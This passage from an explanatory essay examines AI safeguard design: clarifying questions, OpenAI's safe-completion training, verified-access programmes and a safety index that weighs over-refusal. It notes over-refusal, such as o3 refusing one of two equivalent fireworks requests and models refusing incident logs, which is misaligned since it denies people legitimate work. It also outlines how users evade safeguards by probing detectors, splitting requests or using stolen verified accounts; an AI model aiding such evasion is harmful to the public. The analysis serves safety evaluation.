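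If a product responds to a flagged request with a question instead of blocking it, honest users flagged by mistake have to type another message. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the product would question about 10,000 honest users per million requests to reach 90 malicious ones. That may be acceptable in a chatbot but not in a search box, and an AI agent that works unattended may have nobody to ask. Repeated questions also show malicious users which details affect the detector's decision, so they can include the right ones in their next request.

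### Limiting the reply to safe detail

OpenAI trains its models to adjust their replies. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) begin *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* with a failure of the older method, which taught models either to comply or to refuse. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. It answered the one worded like an engineering exercise in full but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

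The newer method, safe completion, judges what the reply would enable. In the first stage of training, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each reply earns a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.10. A general answer that scores 0.6 and 1 gets a reward of 0.60, so training favours it. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the same goal.

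Because the scores are multiplied, a reply with a mild violation can also get a higher reward than a safe one if it is helpful enough. For example, a reply that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety gets 0.72, more than the perfectly safe reply.

To test safe completion, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which used safe completion but differed from o3 in many other ways. In the main test, an LLM graded replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In the controlled comparison, safe completion made replies to dual-use prompts safer, and replies to the other prompts were about as safe as before. GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones.

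Human reviewers then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Replies judged safe: refusal training | Replies judged safe: safe completion | Refusal-trained reply more helpful | Safe-completion reply more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The helpfulness result is more convincing here than in the automated test. The largest gain in that test, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts, but a bare refusal received the lowest score, so adding safety advice to a refusal was enough to raise the score.

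When safe completion fails, its replies tend to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, however, safe completion gave unsafe replies to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour slightly more often. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates mild violations.

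Under this policy, the model should still refuse a user who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information that it would give to somebody else. A user who hides the purpose gets the general answer, and could collect many such answers in separate conversations and combine them. Honest professionals also lose out, because they may need the missing detail. The developer has to train the model to follow the policy, so a company that uses another firm's model depends on that firm's judgment of how much detail is safe.

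Less drastic versions keep the refusal but improve its wording. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that doesn't change which requests are refused, but adds an explanation and constructive suggestions to the refusals. This could also help the person searching for music about suicide.

### Verified access for professionals

A provider can relax its filters for people whose work it has checked. By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after reviewing their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and the security of their systems. It now has two formal programmes. The Cyber Verification Program gives defenders access to some models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives vetted scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research, but keeps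 the safeguards for other subjects.

Verifying users changes the base rate of malicious requests. Suppose it lowers that rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. The precision of a detector with 90% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate would then fall from 15% to under 2%. Blocking makes even less sense for verified users, but reviewing flagged work later may still be worthwhile, because a malicious user in this group could do a great deal of harm.

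Verification requires applicants to hand over information and wait, and the provider has to pay for the checks. People who are abroad or have no recognised employer may find it hard to qualify. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it. Because of the wait, verification helps in an emergency only if the defender enrolled beforehand. A verified account with the right permissions might have let Hugging Face analyse its logs, but an application filed during the break-in would probably have come too late.

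A malicious user could steal a verified account, rent one or work for a verified organisation. Real credentials don't guarantee a harmless purpose either. *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) reports on cases in which the users were scientists. Checking a user's employer would not expose a harmful purpose that the employer shared. Anthropic limits each account to the subjects its owner works on, which at least reduces how much information one mistaken approval can release.

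### Measuring both kinds of error

A buyer who compares models only by how often they refuse harmful requests would favour one that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces a Safety Index meant to avoid this. Four of its five tests are adapted from public benchmarks, and the fifth checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, which carries more weight, and the share of harmless requests of the same kind that it answers.

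The weighting affects which model scores higher. Suppose one model refuses every harmful request but answers only half of the harmless ones, while another refuses 80% of the harmful requests and answers all the harmless ones. With equal weights, they score 75 and 90. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, they score 83 and 87, and at four times as much the first model leads by 90 to 84. A single score therefore depends on a judgement about how serious each error is relative to the other. A music service and a chemistry assistant should look at the two rates separately and apply their own weights.

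Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services, so any filters there can affect the result. It runs downloadable models without external classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same. Testing without classifiers is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker can get, but it understates the safety of a product that runs a downloadable model behind a good detector.

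The first version of the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, leaving out areas where the right response depends heavily on context. This makes the labels easier to agree on but excludes many of the disputes over Fable 5. A model could score very well on the index and still refuse to read an incident responder's logs.
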